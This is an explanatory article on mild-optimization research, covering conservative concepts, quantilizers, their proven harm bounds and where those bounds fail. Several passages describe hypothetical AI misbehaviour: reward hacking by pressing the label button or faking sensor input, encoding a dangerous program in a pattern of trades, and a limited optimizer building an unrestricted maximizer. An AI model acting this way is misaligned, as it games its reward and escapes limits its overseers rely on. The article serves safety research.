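The bound is only as good as b, and Taylor's version learns b with an idealized method that needs unlimited computing power. A practical version might train one network to produce screwdrivers and another to tell them from real ones. Taylor and colleagues expect telling them apart to be easier than producing them. For example, if the system lacks the exact shades of paint on the training screwdrivers, the second network will be able to identify everything it makes as fake.

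The bound is also weaker for many burritos than for one. A long series of draws could reveal most of f, and f itself might contain a dangerous message even if each burrito is only slightly unnatural.

Anomaly detection leaves the ordinary classifier in place and adds a check on whether a new case resembles the training data. Taylor (2016), in *Conservative classifiers*, works out one such rule. The system estimates how likely a case is to come up in use and how likely it was in training, and relies on the classifier with probability

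$$\pi(x) = \min\left\{1,\; d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right\}.$$

Otherwise it aborts, for example by asking a person. With d set to 1, a case that is ten times as likely in use as in training goes to the classifier one time in ten. Designers choose d by weighing the downside of aborting against the worst harm that trusting the classifier could cause.

If the data include timestamps, though, every new case is later than any training case, and the system rejects nearly all of them. Someone has to decide that dates don't matter and ingredients do. That is again a judgment about which differences are harmless, and the user wanted to avoid having to list them all.

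### Causes and sensor readings

The screwdriver example assumes that the learner has a detailed 3D scan of each object, but a camera provides much less information. A wholesome burrito and a poisoned one can produce identical images, so if engineers define the concept by images, it will include both, however narrow it is. It would also include a good photograph of a burrito. Arbital concludes that the boundary has to be drawn around what the AI models as the causes of its sensor data.

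Labels tend to lead the learner away from the intended cause. In the strawberry task, one user shows objects and a second user presses a button for each strawberry. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, imagines that the second user slips on a banana peel and hits the button when the object is a scarf. No concept of strawberries explains that label, but "anything that leads to a button press" explains both it and the labels on the strawberries.

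So for an AI that understands people and buttons, the wrong concept predicts the training data better than the right one. The wrong concept includes a plastic strawberry that fools the user and a small robot that runs over and presses the button. The AI may learn about strawberries long before it understands people, in which case the problem would appear only after the AI became more capable.

Taylor and colleagues sketch a way to direct a system at the causes of its observations. A person puts a real sandwich in a room, and the system records the state its world model assigns to the world at that moment. The system compresses the model's description of each state into a few features, then scores later states by how close their features are to those of the recorded state. If the features have to help predict the system's next observations, they should distinguish a real sandwich from a printed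 picture of one, because the two would look different when the camera moved.

If the system plugs its sensors into a virtual world of its own making, every later observation can match those from a real sandwich, so these features wouldn't distinguish the two. Taylor and colleagues suggest also requiring the features to change slowly. Just before plugging itself in, the system could still have looked and found no sandwich, so its features at that moment are far from the goal. If the features can't jump, they must still be far from the goal at the next moment. Taylor and colleagues consider this idea worth exploring but haven't formalized it.

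### What gets through a narrow concept

Even a concept drawn around the right causes can fail under strong optimization. Arbital warns that relying on conservatism to restrain a very powerful optimizer requires it to have no loopholes. The idea might turn out to be simple enough to have none.

A simple concept that looks narrow could still include very unusual instances. As an invented example, suppose a concept requires 20 features of a burrito, such as its saltiness, acidity and temperature, to lie within the range of the examples. An optimizer whose score rises with all 20 features will choose a burrito near the top of every range. If one ordinary burrito in ten is in the top tenth of the range for each feature, and the features are independent, only one in $10^{20}$ is in the top tenth for all of them. The chosen burrito therefore fits the concept but is unlike anything people have eaten.

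Picking at random inside the boundary doesn't solve this either. In a ball with 100 dimensions, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. *Open-Category Classification* describes this as an advantage because it makes concepts easier to measure, but it also means a uniform draw from such a concept nearly always lands close to the edge. To get ordinary burritos, the system has to draw each kind of burrito about as often as it actually occurs, which requires a distribution as well as a boundary.

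It also can't just choose the most probable burrito. A commenter on *Learning a concept using only positive examples* suggested making burritos that take little information to describe, given good recipes. Taylor answered that most of the information in a burrito concerns the random arrangement of its atoms, so this method would produce small, cold, crystalline burritos.

Arbital suggests treating an object as exceptional when it alone has the property the optimizer wants, which might catch some of these cases. But every burrito the AI plans is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it. The definition would have to ignore that property while still counting the dangerous ones.

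A conservative concept can also fail without a clever search. If somebody cooked all five training burritos in a pan that leaches lead, every concept that fits them accepts burritos that contain lead. Narrowing the concept can't exclude those burritos, because even the narrowest concept includes the training examples. A narrower concept may even require lead.

Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, told Taylor and colleagues about a real case of a shared accident. His laboratory prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days, and a classifier distinguished the bugs remarkably well by the size of the bubbles in the slides. A conservative concept would probably have required both the right bug and the right bubbles, which would have been safer but would have rejected the same kind of bug on a slide from another day.

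In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017) argues that an accidental feature shared by the training examples can even favor dangerous engineering. In his example, all the training burritos date from a period when a distant gamma-ray burst had raised the amount of radioactive carbon-14 in food. By the time the system cooks, the radiation has faded, so no ordinary burrito fits the learned distribution. Some of the training burritos also contained bits of tin foil, so the system tolerates metal. It can therefore make a burrito that fits by filling it with nanomachines that remove some of the ordinary carbon-12, raising the proportion of carbon-14. Access to nanomachines thus lowers the system's measured unnaturalness.

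Taylor objected that a burrito full of nanomachines would surely be very unnatural. Armstrong replied that it would be unnatural but still possible, whereas the learned distribution ruled out ordinary burritos, and admitted that he might have chosen a better example. Taylor seems right about the details, since a good model would be unlikely to confuse tin foil with nanomachines, and the idealized method she proposed never gives any burrito a probability of exactly zero. But Armstrong's general point doesn't depend on those details. Heavy engineering can sometimes reproduce an accidental feature shared by all the examples when ordinary cooking can't.

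A concept of a burrito also covers only the burrito, not what the AI does to the kitchen, the neighbors or the food supply while making one. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an AI that builds a house for a homeless family out of materials stripped from nearby houses. The new house may fit the concept of a typical house even though building it damaged the others.

Conservative planning doesn't help when the ordinary methods are bad. In Arbital's smiling-faces example, a conservative planner could use heroin to make people smile, because existing drugs like heroin already do that.

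These failures all come from letting in too much, but a conservative system can also exclude too much. Taylor notes that any new way of making burritos yields burritos that earlier methods were unlikely to produce. Most of these burritos are harmless, but the measure of unnaturalness doesn't separate them from the harmful ones, so the system might be unable to act. This hardly matters for burritos, but it would matter a great deal for an AI that has to find a new medicine, because anything too close to the known drugs may be useless.

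*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes a similar drawback for a whole agent that Michael Cohen designed with Marcus Hutter. The agent tends to avoid causing unprecedented events, and designers can adjust how pessimistic it is. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is probably less likely to outperform a human.

### Asking the user, and extending the concept

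The usual way to handle both kinds of error is to have the system ask the user. Suppose a nanomachine could make a burrito with fewer side effects than any normal recipe. Arbital suggests that the AI flag the nanomachine as a non-conservative step and present it to the user before doing anything. The AI can then still use the better plan, but only if the user approves.

Asking the user helps only if the AI asks about the right thing. In the tank fable, a classifier meant to recognize tanks learns to recognize bright pictures instead. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a hypothetical in which the classifier tries to refine this concept by showing the user random pixels at medium brightness. The user, with no idea what is going on, answers "not tanks" each time, so the classifier concludes that only very sunny pictures count as tanks. It should have asked whether the user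 meant tanks or bright pictures.

One way to discover the second idea is to generate random instances of the learned concept and compare them with the real examples. Tanks appear in all the positive examples but not in random bright pictures. The comparison would reveal the lead in the burritos only if the random burritos sometimes lacked it and the system could detect the difference.

The user's answer can also mislead the AI. If the AI makes a convincing plastic strawberry, the user presses the button, and the AI takes this as proof that plastic strawberries count. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that the AI may have to describe the alternatives to the user, or show a hypothetical case in detail from several angles, without testing real objects. Flagging is at best a partial solution, because it helps when the AI knows that something is unusual and the user can judge it. With a hidden poison,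 the AI may not know that anything is unusual, and the user may not be able to judge it.

Armstrong has pursued nearly the opposite aim, which he calls concept extrapolation. He wants an AI to extend a concept sensibly when the world changes, so that it doesn't have to stay close to the old examples. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI alignment podcast AXRP, he describes an AI that learns its reward from images in which smiling people appear with the word "happy" and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The word always matches the face in these images, but it may not once the AI becomes able to change the text.

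A conservative concept would accept only smiling faces with "happy" written on them. Armstrong's method generates several candidates for what the reward might have meant, here the face or the word, and then chooses or combines them. It finds the candidates using unlabelled data. If every training image shows a 0 above a 0 or a 1 above a 1, each curve of each digit could be the feature that matters. Once the AI sees many unlabelled images of a 0 above a 1, it has reason to consider the top and bottom digits separately.

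Armstrong also accepts some caution, in that an AI unsure between two extensions can pursue a mixture that does reasonably well on both. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that two extensions may call for exactly opposite things, so no mixture would suit both. Armstrong agreed that such mixtures are a placeholder and don't always work, though he thought real human values rarely reverse for no reason. He regards asking people as a stopgap for current systems. He thinks choosing the right extension is often easier than getting it onto the list of candidates.

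Unanimous learning has much the same difficulty, since it too needs the right hypothesis in its set. But a conservative system with a poor set of hypotheses can still refuse when they disagree, while a system built to extrapolate is more likely to go ahead. Refusal seems the better policy for burritos, because ordinary burritos are good enough. For a new medicine, the AI will need some extrapolation, and Armstrong says that how well it works is more a question for experiments than for theory.

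### Are conservative concepts a natural kind?

Taylor and colleagues leave open whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects a real division, as the chemical elements do, rather than a label for several loosely related ideas. If they are, good methods should mostly agree on what counts as a conservative concept of a burrito, and engineers would have a definite target.

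The methods so far give some reason for doubt. In the number game, a penalty for width can select any of the four rules, depending on w. Unanimity selects the primes, but only because the designer included them among the hypotheses. A generative model scores how natural a case is but sets no boundary. Still, all these methods favor cases close to the examples, and disagreement about small cases might disappear with more data. A commenter on Arbital's page expected machine learning researchers to treat the proposal as ambiguity detection plus unanimous learning until someone offered another concrete version.

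Few people seem to be working on the question under its original name. In June 2026, the AI Alignment Forum's *Conservatism (AI)* page was still a stub, and most of its top-listed posts were four to six years old. Related mathematical work continues elsewhere. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees only positive examples but has to classify both positive and negative cases, much like an AI that has seen only five burritos.

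## What is proved about quantilizers and where the guarantee stops

Quantilizers have an exact definition and a theorem about how much harm they can do, both of which conservative concepts still lack. Taylor presented them in a 2016 workshop paper. The theorem assumes that people can find a safe base distribution and that whatever the proxy score leaves out can only be harmful. Later criticism has mostly concerned these two assumptions and what happens when a quantilizer acts many times.

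### The definition and the bound

Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and U(a) its expected proxy score. Rank the actions from the highest score to the lowest, breaking ties in any way, and let G(a) be the total probability under γ of the actions ranked above a. For any q above 0 and up to 1, a q-quantilizer takes action a with probability

$$Q_q(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\min\{\gamma(a),\; \max\{0,\; q - G(a)\}\}.$$

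An action that lies entirely within the top fraction q gets probability γ(a)/q. An action below the cutoff gets zero, and one that straddles it gets the remaining probability. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates γ. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that have nonzero probability under γ.

The formula never gives an action more than γ(a)/q. So for any hidden cost c that is never negative,

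$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

The limit is 10 times γ's expected cost when q is 10%, and 100 times when q is 1%. Designers can use this limit without knowing c, as long as they have some reason to believe that γ's expected cost is small.

An invented version of MIRI's stock-market agent is scored on profit, and γ describes what human traders do. One human trade in 100,000 is a manipulation that crashes the market and costs everyone else 20 million dollars, a loss the score doesn't include.

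| Trade | Probability under γ | Profit (dollars) | 10%-quantilizer | 1%-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation that crashes the market | 0.001% | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Excellent trade | 1.999% | 10,000 | 19.99% | 99.9% |
| Good trade | 18% | 2,000 | 80% | 0 |
| Ordinary trade | 70% | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Losing trade | 10% | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The expected hidden cost is 200 dollars per trade for the humans, 2,000 for the 10%-quantilizer and 20,000 for the 1%-quantilizer, exactly as high as the bound allows. With that cost subtracted from the profit, the humans gain about 620 dollars per trade and the 10%-quantilizer about 1,700. The 1%-quantilizer loses about 9,000, and a maximizer, which crashes the market every time, loses 19 million. So a quantilizer can do better than the people it is based on, but only if q isn't too small.

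### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in one sense. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the result for a designer who wants the best guaranteed performance. We can think of this as a game where the designer chooses a strategy S, and an adversary who has seen S then decides which actions have hidden costs. The adversary must choose costs whose expected value under γ is at most some number k.

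The adversary does the most damage by putting the entire cost on the action with the highest density ratio, S(a)/γ(a). If that ratio is 1/q, the expected cost under S is k/q. If S ever takes an action that γ never takes, the adversary can make that action arbitrarily harmful without using any of the budget.

A designer who wants to keep the cost at or below k/q must therefore keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. The q-quantilizer gets the best expected score within that limit by starting at the top of the ranking and giving each action as much probability as the limit allows, until the probabilities add up to one. The designer can then choose the q that maximizes the expected score minus k/q. In the trading example, with k at 200 dollars, the best q is 20%, which guarantees about 1,850 dollars per trade.

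Arbital describes the same adversary to explain why a quantilizer spreads its probability over a range of good outcomes. If the quantilizer aimed at a single outcome that would otherwise be very improbable, the adversary could make that outcome disastrous.

The theorem gives a reason to prefer quantilizers to some alternatives that look just as cautious. For example, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of its score and its similarity to human behavior may well settle on one best action. Carey points out that when the actions form a continuous range, any single action has zero probability under γ, so there is no limit to the harm that action might do.

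But the quantilizer is the best strategy only for someone who knows nothing about the hidden cost beyond the budget. Someone who knows that the score is least reliable at the very top could also discard the highest-scoring actions. In the trading example, dropping the most profitable 0.001% of trades would prevent the crash with almost no loss of profit. The adversary is also more hostile than most environments, since hidden costs need not fall on the actions the quantilizer favors most. Designers still have some reason to plan for such an adversary, because edge cases tend to have high scores.

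### When the score leaves out benefits too

Taylor's bound assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. Carey drops this assumption and writes an action's true performance as U(a) + I(a), where I is the unstated part of the reward, so a hidden cost is a negative I. Carey still assumes that I averages at least −k under γ. The idea is that if good teachers leave something out of their instructions, they have to show it in what they do.

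Suppose the unstated part can be positive but is never more than c. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

With q at 10%, each extra dollar of possible hidden benefit lowers the guarantee by nine dollars, because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 trades at a trading desk do one dollar of hidden harm and the other does 999 dollars of hidden good. The average is zero, so γ looks harmless. But if the beneficial trade makes little profit, the quantilizer discards it and does a dollar of harm every time. Multiplying γ's average by 1/q misses this harm because the result is still zero.

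If nothing limits the hidden benefits, each harm in this example could be a million dollars and the average could still be zero. The best strategy therefore depends on what the designer knows about I:

| Known limit on the unstated reward I | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | A quantilizer | $\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - k/q - (1-q)c/q$ |
| Never below −c | Pure maximizing or pure imitation, whichever figure is higher | $\max U - c$, or $\mathbb{E}_\gamma[U] - k$ |
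| None | Pure imitation | $\mathbb{E}_\gamma[U] - k$ |

The limit on harm in the middle row helps a maximizer as much as a cautious agent, because the maximizer can never lose more than c. The adversary can place all of γ's hidden benefits on the actions that a quantilizer discards, and a harm of c on every action it keeps. The quantilizer then has the same loss as the maximizer and a lower score.

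In the last row, even a small departure from γ is unsafe in theory, because an adversary can assign an enormous harm to the actions the agent takes more often than γ and an offsetting benefit to the actions it takes less often.

The first row seems reasonable for a burrito, which can poison someone but can do little good beyond feeding them. It is less reasonable for an AI with wide influence over the world. Carey concludes that quantilizers have useful guarantees only when the unstated reward has an upper limit, though they may help in practice over a wider range of tasks.

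Ordinary actions add to the problem because their effects over decades may be extremely good or extremely bad. Even a delayed lunch changes who meets whom. Taylor worried that a superintelligence might be able to predict which actions would turn out well or badly, and MIRI lists this as one of the cases where quantilizers behave poorly.

Suppose half of all ordinary actions leave the world a billion dollars better off than doing nothing, and the other half leave it a billion dollars worse off. Counting only the harms, the expected cost under γ is 500 million dollars, and the bound for a 10%-quantilizer is 5 billion. The bound is correct but useless, because no single action does more than a billion dollars of damage. If the score is unrelated to these effects, the quantilizer will do about as well as the humans, whose effects average out to zero. But the harmful actions might tend to score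 higher, in which case the quantilizer would keep the harms and lose the benefits that used to cancel them.

### Where the base distribution comes from

Everything so far takes γ as given. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The apple is very likely to be safe even if nobody has inspected it, whereas optimizing as hard as possible might mean choosing only among bad apples. But someone has to supply a heap that is mostly good, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such trusted distributions come from.

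A quantilizer's safety depends on the base distribution γ, not on picking at random. If γ gives equal probability to every possible sequence of motor commands, it contains no information about what people consider normal, and the top 1% may contain few actions that a person would ever take. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines quantilizers with a uniform γ of this kind in its analysis of decision rules that tend to seek power.

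In MIRI's example of a useful γ, an AI has to cure cancer. The AI could reduce cancer rates by giving people another terminal illness, so that fewer of them live long enough to get cancer. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if γ assigns the plan a low probability, as it would if γ reflects what doctors do.

The obvious source of such a distribution is a program that learns to predict people, but a very good one may assign almost all the probability to a single action. Suppose it assigns 99.9% to one action and divides the remaining 0.1% among all the others. A 1%-quantilizer then takes the predicted action at least 90% of the time, even if every other action scores higher. To do much better than the person, the quantilizer needs a q of around 0.1% or less, and it would then be choosing among actions to which the program assigns extremely low probabilities. Those probabilities may be due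 more to quirks of the program than to anything about the person.

The person could act randomly on purpose, but it isn't clear how they would do this sensibly. Engineers could instead have the program predict what the person would have done in slightly different circumstances, such as if the options were in another order, the room were warmer or the person had a different word in mind. People often choose one reasonable plan over another only because it occurred to them first, so this should produce a range of reasonable plans. It can also produce bad ones, since someone who imagines a warmer room may leave their jacket at home when it is cold.

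Another option is to give more probability to actions with less impact instead of modeling people. That requires a good impact measure, which is a research problem of its own.

Even if a suitable γ exists, engineers usually have only a sample from it. Carey notes that a trained quantilizer only approximates the one in the theorem. With 1,000 recorded human actions, a 1%-quantilizer has ten to learn from. If it extrapolates badly from those ten, it may do things that people never do, and the bound doesn't cover those actions.

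### Repeated decisions

The bound applies to one decision. If a quantilizer makes T separate decisions, each action can be up to 1/q times as likely as under γ, so the whole sequence can be up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely. With q at 10% and ten decisions, that factor is ten billion.

Taylor illustrates this with two games. In each, the player picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as the score, and γ is uniform. An agent that quantilizes each game separately with q at 12.5% picks both numbers between 0.875 and 1. Under γ, both numbers fall in that range one time in 64. If all the hidden cost comes from such pairs, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the expected cost under γ.

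The agent could instead quantilize the pair of numbers as a single action. It would then choose among the top 12.5% of pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5, and incur only 8 times γ's cost. But its average total would be lower than the smaller square's 1.875, because it could also choose pairs like 0.5 and 1.

If the hidden harms of separate decisions simply add up, and each decision does at most 1/q times the harm it would under γ, then the total harm is also at most 1/q times what it would be under γ. This seems to fit a cook who makes one burrito a day, provided that no harm builds up from one day to the next.

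The assumption that costs add up fails if the harm comes from the pattern of actions, as another of Taylor's examples shows. An AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and γ gives each choice a 50% chance. Another computer happens to record every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, then runs the resulting file as a program after a million minutes. If the trades encode a dangerous AI, the result is a catastrophe, although no single trade was more than twice as likely as under γ. Taylor doesn't expect quantilizers to do this by accident, and thinks that quantilizing each choice separately is usually not dangerous. Taylor left open whether some weaker assumption would permit ordinary repetition while ruling out coded messages.

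The safe alternative is to quantilize once, over complete plans, which keeps the factor at 1/q however long the plan is, but the agent then has much less influence over each step. With q at 1/128, an agent that plans a million minutes of trades has about as much control as if it chose the trades for seven of those minutes and left the rest to coin flips.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, studies quantilizing agents that move through a long series of situations and may receive false rewards. Their agent uses a reward threshold in place of q, and they leave open when an agent could learn to adjust that threshold by itself. They assume an ergodic setting, which means roughly that the agent can always get back to any situation from any other, so they leave out irreversible harm, the kind that matters most for a powerful AI.

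### Rare successes and sampling from a language model

A quantilizer can only choose from the actions γ contains. If a fraction p of those actions succeed at a task, the quantilizer's chance of success is at most p/q. Most cooks can make a burrito, so this limit matters little for that task. But suppose a human researcher would solve some problem in quantum chemistry one time in a million. To have a 50% chance of solving it, a quantilizer needs a q of two in a million, and the bound then allows up to 500,000 times γ's hidden cost. A disaster that γ causes one time in a billion could happen one time in 2,000.

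A quantilizer is generally useful for a task if disasters are much rarer than successes under γ. No value of q helps if all the high-scoring actions are harmful, because the proxy score itself is then bad.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn applies this reasoning to language models. Jermyn argues that the natural way to build a quantilizer is to train a model on human writing and prompt it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. The system then samples 1/q descriptions and uses the best one. This gives about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of selection, each of which halves the possibilities. Each extra bit doubles the computation, so a hundred samples give about 6.6 bits and a million give about 20. Jermyn suspects that spending the computation on a larger model or longer training would be more competitive.

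Taking the best of N samples from γ has the same limit on harm as quantilizing with q = 1/N. An action can't be the best sample unless it is one of the N, so its probability is at most N times what it was under γ. But best-of-N selects a little less reliably, because with 100 samples there is a 37% chance that none comes from the top 1%.

Jermyn also argues that power and danger increase together. A model that plays a typical good person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry. Prompting it to play an extremely capable person makes both more likely. Quantilizing with a small q produces still more unusual characters, such as a biologist having the best insight of their life, or a deceptive AI that pretends to be a biologist. Even the ordinary prompt can produce someone who merely thinks of themselves as good. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to the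 underlying model, because a quantilizer that is more powerful than the model is also more dangerous.

In a short forum note, Carey makes the related point that a language model already behaves like a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the probability that a human would have written the prompt. Conditioning on an event with probability p can make an outcome up to 1/p times as likely, so a prompt that people would write one time in a billion weakens the bound by a factor of a billion, before any selection among the answers. This only matters if the designer is trusting human writing as a whole. A designer with good reason to trust how people would answer that particular prompt can use those answers as γ, and then the prompt doesn't weaken the bound.

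The first reply to Jermyn was that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that don't start from human behavior at all, not to make language models safer, and only in cases where the training data is safe and the task doesn't require much selection. On this view, the tradeoff between selection and safety matters less than whether the training data was safe. Engineers might also avoid the extra computation for sampling by training a second model on the selected answers. The reply seems right about what quantilizers are for, and Taylor always compared them with a maximizer. But it doesn't answer Jermyn's main point for hard tasks, which require a lot of selection.

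Taylor's bound holds for hidden costs of any size, provided that they are never negative and that their average under γ is finite. Another commenter objected that the guarantee disappears unless the hidden cost of each action has an upper limit, and Jermyn agreed and doubted that useful limits exist. They had the condition backwards, because the hidden cost is the negative of Carey's unstated reward, so an upper limit on the reward is a lower limit on the cost. If the designer knew only an upper limit on the cost, the quantilizer would do worse than maximizing or imitation.

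A third commenter suggested improving the model gradually. Engineers would train it on data that includes rewards, ask for results in the top 5%, and use those results as new training data. Repeating this would slowly raise the standard for a fairly good biologist in the model's output, so nobody would have to ask for the world's best. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI, but saw no reason why a gradual path couldn't also lead to a dangerous model. The bound supports this doubt, because if each round fully replaced the old distribution with its top 5%, an action could be 3.2 million times as likely after five rounds as it was in the original human data.

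Taylor's paper describes a possible way around the tradeoff, called targeted impact. According to MIRI, this requires the quantilizer to have low impact in some restricted domain but not overall, which might give much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional cost. Jermyn could not follow the argument because it seemed to lead to the same algorithm as before, and asked readers to explain it, but nobody who replied did so.

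### Whether the agent would build a maximizer

A limit on how hard an AI optimizes doesn't help much if the AI can remove it or build a second AI without it. Armstrong raised this problem for satisficers, which accept any plan above a threshold, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A maximizer with the same goal always makes the decision with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So becoming a maximizer never lowers a satisficer's expected score, unless others punish it for being a maximizer. For an AI that can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be the simplest way to pass the threshold.

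In a commenter's example, a satisficer on a game show wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. The host tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can refuse and get 10 instead. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss her expected prize is only 8.5. If she first rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will hold out for the 10, which raises her expected prize to 9 and meets her threshold.

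Others replied that she could plan in advance to refuse the 9 paperclips. Armstrong took this as further support, since a satisficer that plans so well already acts like a maximizer. A different objection is that a satisficer whose plan passes the threshold has no reason to change anything. That is true, but it also has no reason to avoid changing. Armstrong's argument therefore establishes less than its title suggests, because satisficers don't always turn into maximizers, although their decision rule allows it.

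Arbital therefore calls satisficing reflectively consistent, since a satisficer can approve of its own way of deciding, but not reflectively stable. This can be a problem even if the satisficer doesn't rewrite itself completely, because at many points in a computation, a step that takes the best option is as easy to add as one that takes a random good option.

The limit on how often a quantilizer takes an action also applies to building a maximizer. If the probability of building one under γ is one in a billion, a 1%-quantilizer builds one with probability at most one in ten million, even if the maximizer would score extremely well. According to MIRI's announcement, maximizing can be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. For a single decision, Taylor's bound includes whatever harm the maximizer would do. If γ's expected hidden cost is small, disastrous maximizers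 must be rare under γ, and the quantilizer can build them at most 1/q times as often.

This protection depends on whose actions γ is based on, since AI engineers build optimizers and cooks don't. If one engineer in 50 would respond to a hard problem by training a powerful optimizer, and that approach has the highest expected score, a 1%-quantilizer will choose it every time. A quantilizer that makes many decisions could also build a maximizer through steps that each look ordinary.

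The bound also covers only the action the system outputs, and it assumes that the system computes the quantilizer's formula correctly. Ranking the actions requires predicting their results, which may take a powerful search for difficult tasks. A concern raised on Arbital is "daemons", optimizing processes that might arise inside such a computation or that the AI might set off in the world. Their optimizing power should count toward the AI's limit, even if creating them took very little effort.

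Arbital also rejects "without unreasonable effort" as a definition of mildness, for the same reason. A sufficiently advanced and lazy human would start building an AGI to do the work, since that takes only bounded effort. A better rule might let a mild optimizer build another AI only if the new one is at least as mild. Nobody has worked out how to state that rule for an AI with limited computing power. Arbital expects progress to come from theory at first, because current learning programs and toy problems don't show the difficulty clearly.

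## Whether either makes the other redundant

Either safeguard would make the other redundant if it worked perfectly, but designers can't count on perfection from either. A conservative concept may still include a few harmful burritos, which a strong search can find, and a quantilizer can multiply the harm human cooks already do. A made-up example with round numbers shows how much each safeguard contributes when both are flawed.

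Suppose a kitchen robot has 10,000 plans for making a burrito, all equally likely under the base distribution γ. Ten plans are harmful, each with a hidden cost of 1,000, and the others have no hidden cost. A robot that drew a plan from γ would have an expected hidden cost of 1. A conservative concept C admits only the 500 plans whose burritos closely resemble the training examples, and two of those plans are harmful.

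Nobody knows how the proxy score ranks the harmful plans, so the table gives the worst case, in which those plans score as high as possible.

| Agent | Plans it chooses among | Harmful ones, at worst | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | The best of all 10,000 | 1 of 1 | 1,000 |
| Maximizer inside C | The best of the 500 in C | 1 of 1 | 1,000 |
| 1%-quantilizer | The top 100 of all 10,000 | 10 of 100 | 100 |
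| 1%-quantilizer that ranks every plan outside C last | The top 100 of the 500 in C | 2 of 100 | 20 |

The concept does not improve the maximizer's worst case. It removes eight of the ten harmful plans, but the maximizer could still choose one of the remaining two. For the quantilizer, the same concept reduces the worst case by a factor of five, because the expected harm depends on how many of its 100 plans are harmful.

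That reduction could determine whether anyone should switch the robot on. In Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers*, the agent can do nothing, and it acts only if its guaranteed result is better. If every plan the robot might choose scores 50 on the same scale as the costs, the quantilizer alone guarantees only −50 and should stay idle. With the concept, it guarantees 30, so it can act. Still, a 2% chance of a poisoned burrito is much too high for a restaurant, so a real design would need a larger q or a better concept.

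The worst case is pessimistic, but harmful plans do tend to score well. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Curse* explains that optimizing a score favors options whose scores are too high, even when the score is locally unbiased, and the robot's score is 1,000 too high for every harmful plan.

If harm is unrelated to the score, the maximizer and the quantilizer both have an expected cost of 1, the same as a random cook, and adding the concept raises it to 4 for both. C excludes 80% of the harmful plans but 95% of all plans, so the harmful share rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. A concept like this helps when the search tends toward harm and is slightly counterproductive otherwise.

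### The combined bound

The figure of 20 follows from a general rule. Let γ(C) be the total probability of C under the base distribution, and suppose it is at least q. If every plan in C ranks above every plan outside it, the top fraction q lies entirely inside C, so the quantilizer never takes a plan outside C. It takes each plan inside C with probability at most γ(a)/q, as any quantilizer does. Therefore

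$$\mathbb{E}[c] = \sum_{a \in C} Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{a \in C}\gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The sum on the right is the part of γ's expected cost that lies inside C. In the kitchen example, it is 2 × 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2, and multiplying by 100 gives a bound of 20. Without the concept, the sum covers all ten harmful plans and equals 1, so the bound is 100.

The concept thus reduces the expected cost that selection can amplify, while the quantilizer limits the amplification. Inside C the expected cost is only 0.2, but a maximizer may choose with certainty a plan that has probability 1 in 10,000 under γ. Multiplying 0.2 by that density ratio of 10,000 gives a bound of 2,000, but the worst case is 1,000 because no single plan has a higher cost.

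The condition that γ(C) be at least q matters. Suppose the designers draw C so narrowly that it admits only 40 plans, still including two harmful ones. A 1%-quantilizer has to choose among 100 plans, so it takes the other 60 from outside C. Those 60 could include the other eight harmful plans, which would bring the worst case back up to 100.

The designers could have the robot do nothing, or ask a person, in the 60% of cases where it picks a plan outside C. This keeps the worst case at 20, but the robot makes lunch only 40% of the time. They could instead reduce q to 0.4%, so that the robot chooses only among the 40 plans in C, but this raises the worst case to 50. A concept can therefore be too narrow for its quantilizer, even if every plan it allows is useful.

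### The order of the two restrictions

Another natural way to combine the safeguards is to discard every plan outside C and then take the top 1% of what remains. One percent of 500 is only five plans, and two of them may be harmful, so the worst-case expected cost is 400, four times that of the quantilizer with no concept.

The problem is that both steps move the robot away from γ. Keeping only the plans in C makes each of them 20 times as likely, and taking the top 1% of those multiplies the probability by another 100, so the five remaining plans are each 2,000 times as likely as they were under γ. In terms of the bits of unnaturalness from Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, restricting the robot to C adds about 4.3 bits and quantilizing at 1% adds another 6.6, for a total of about 11.

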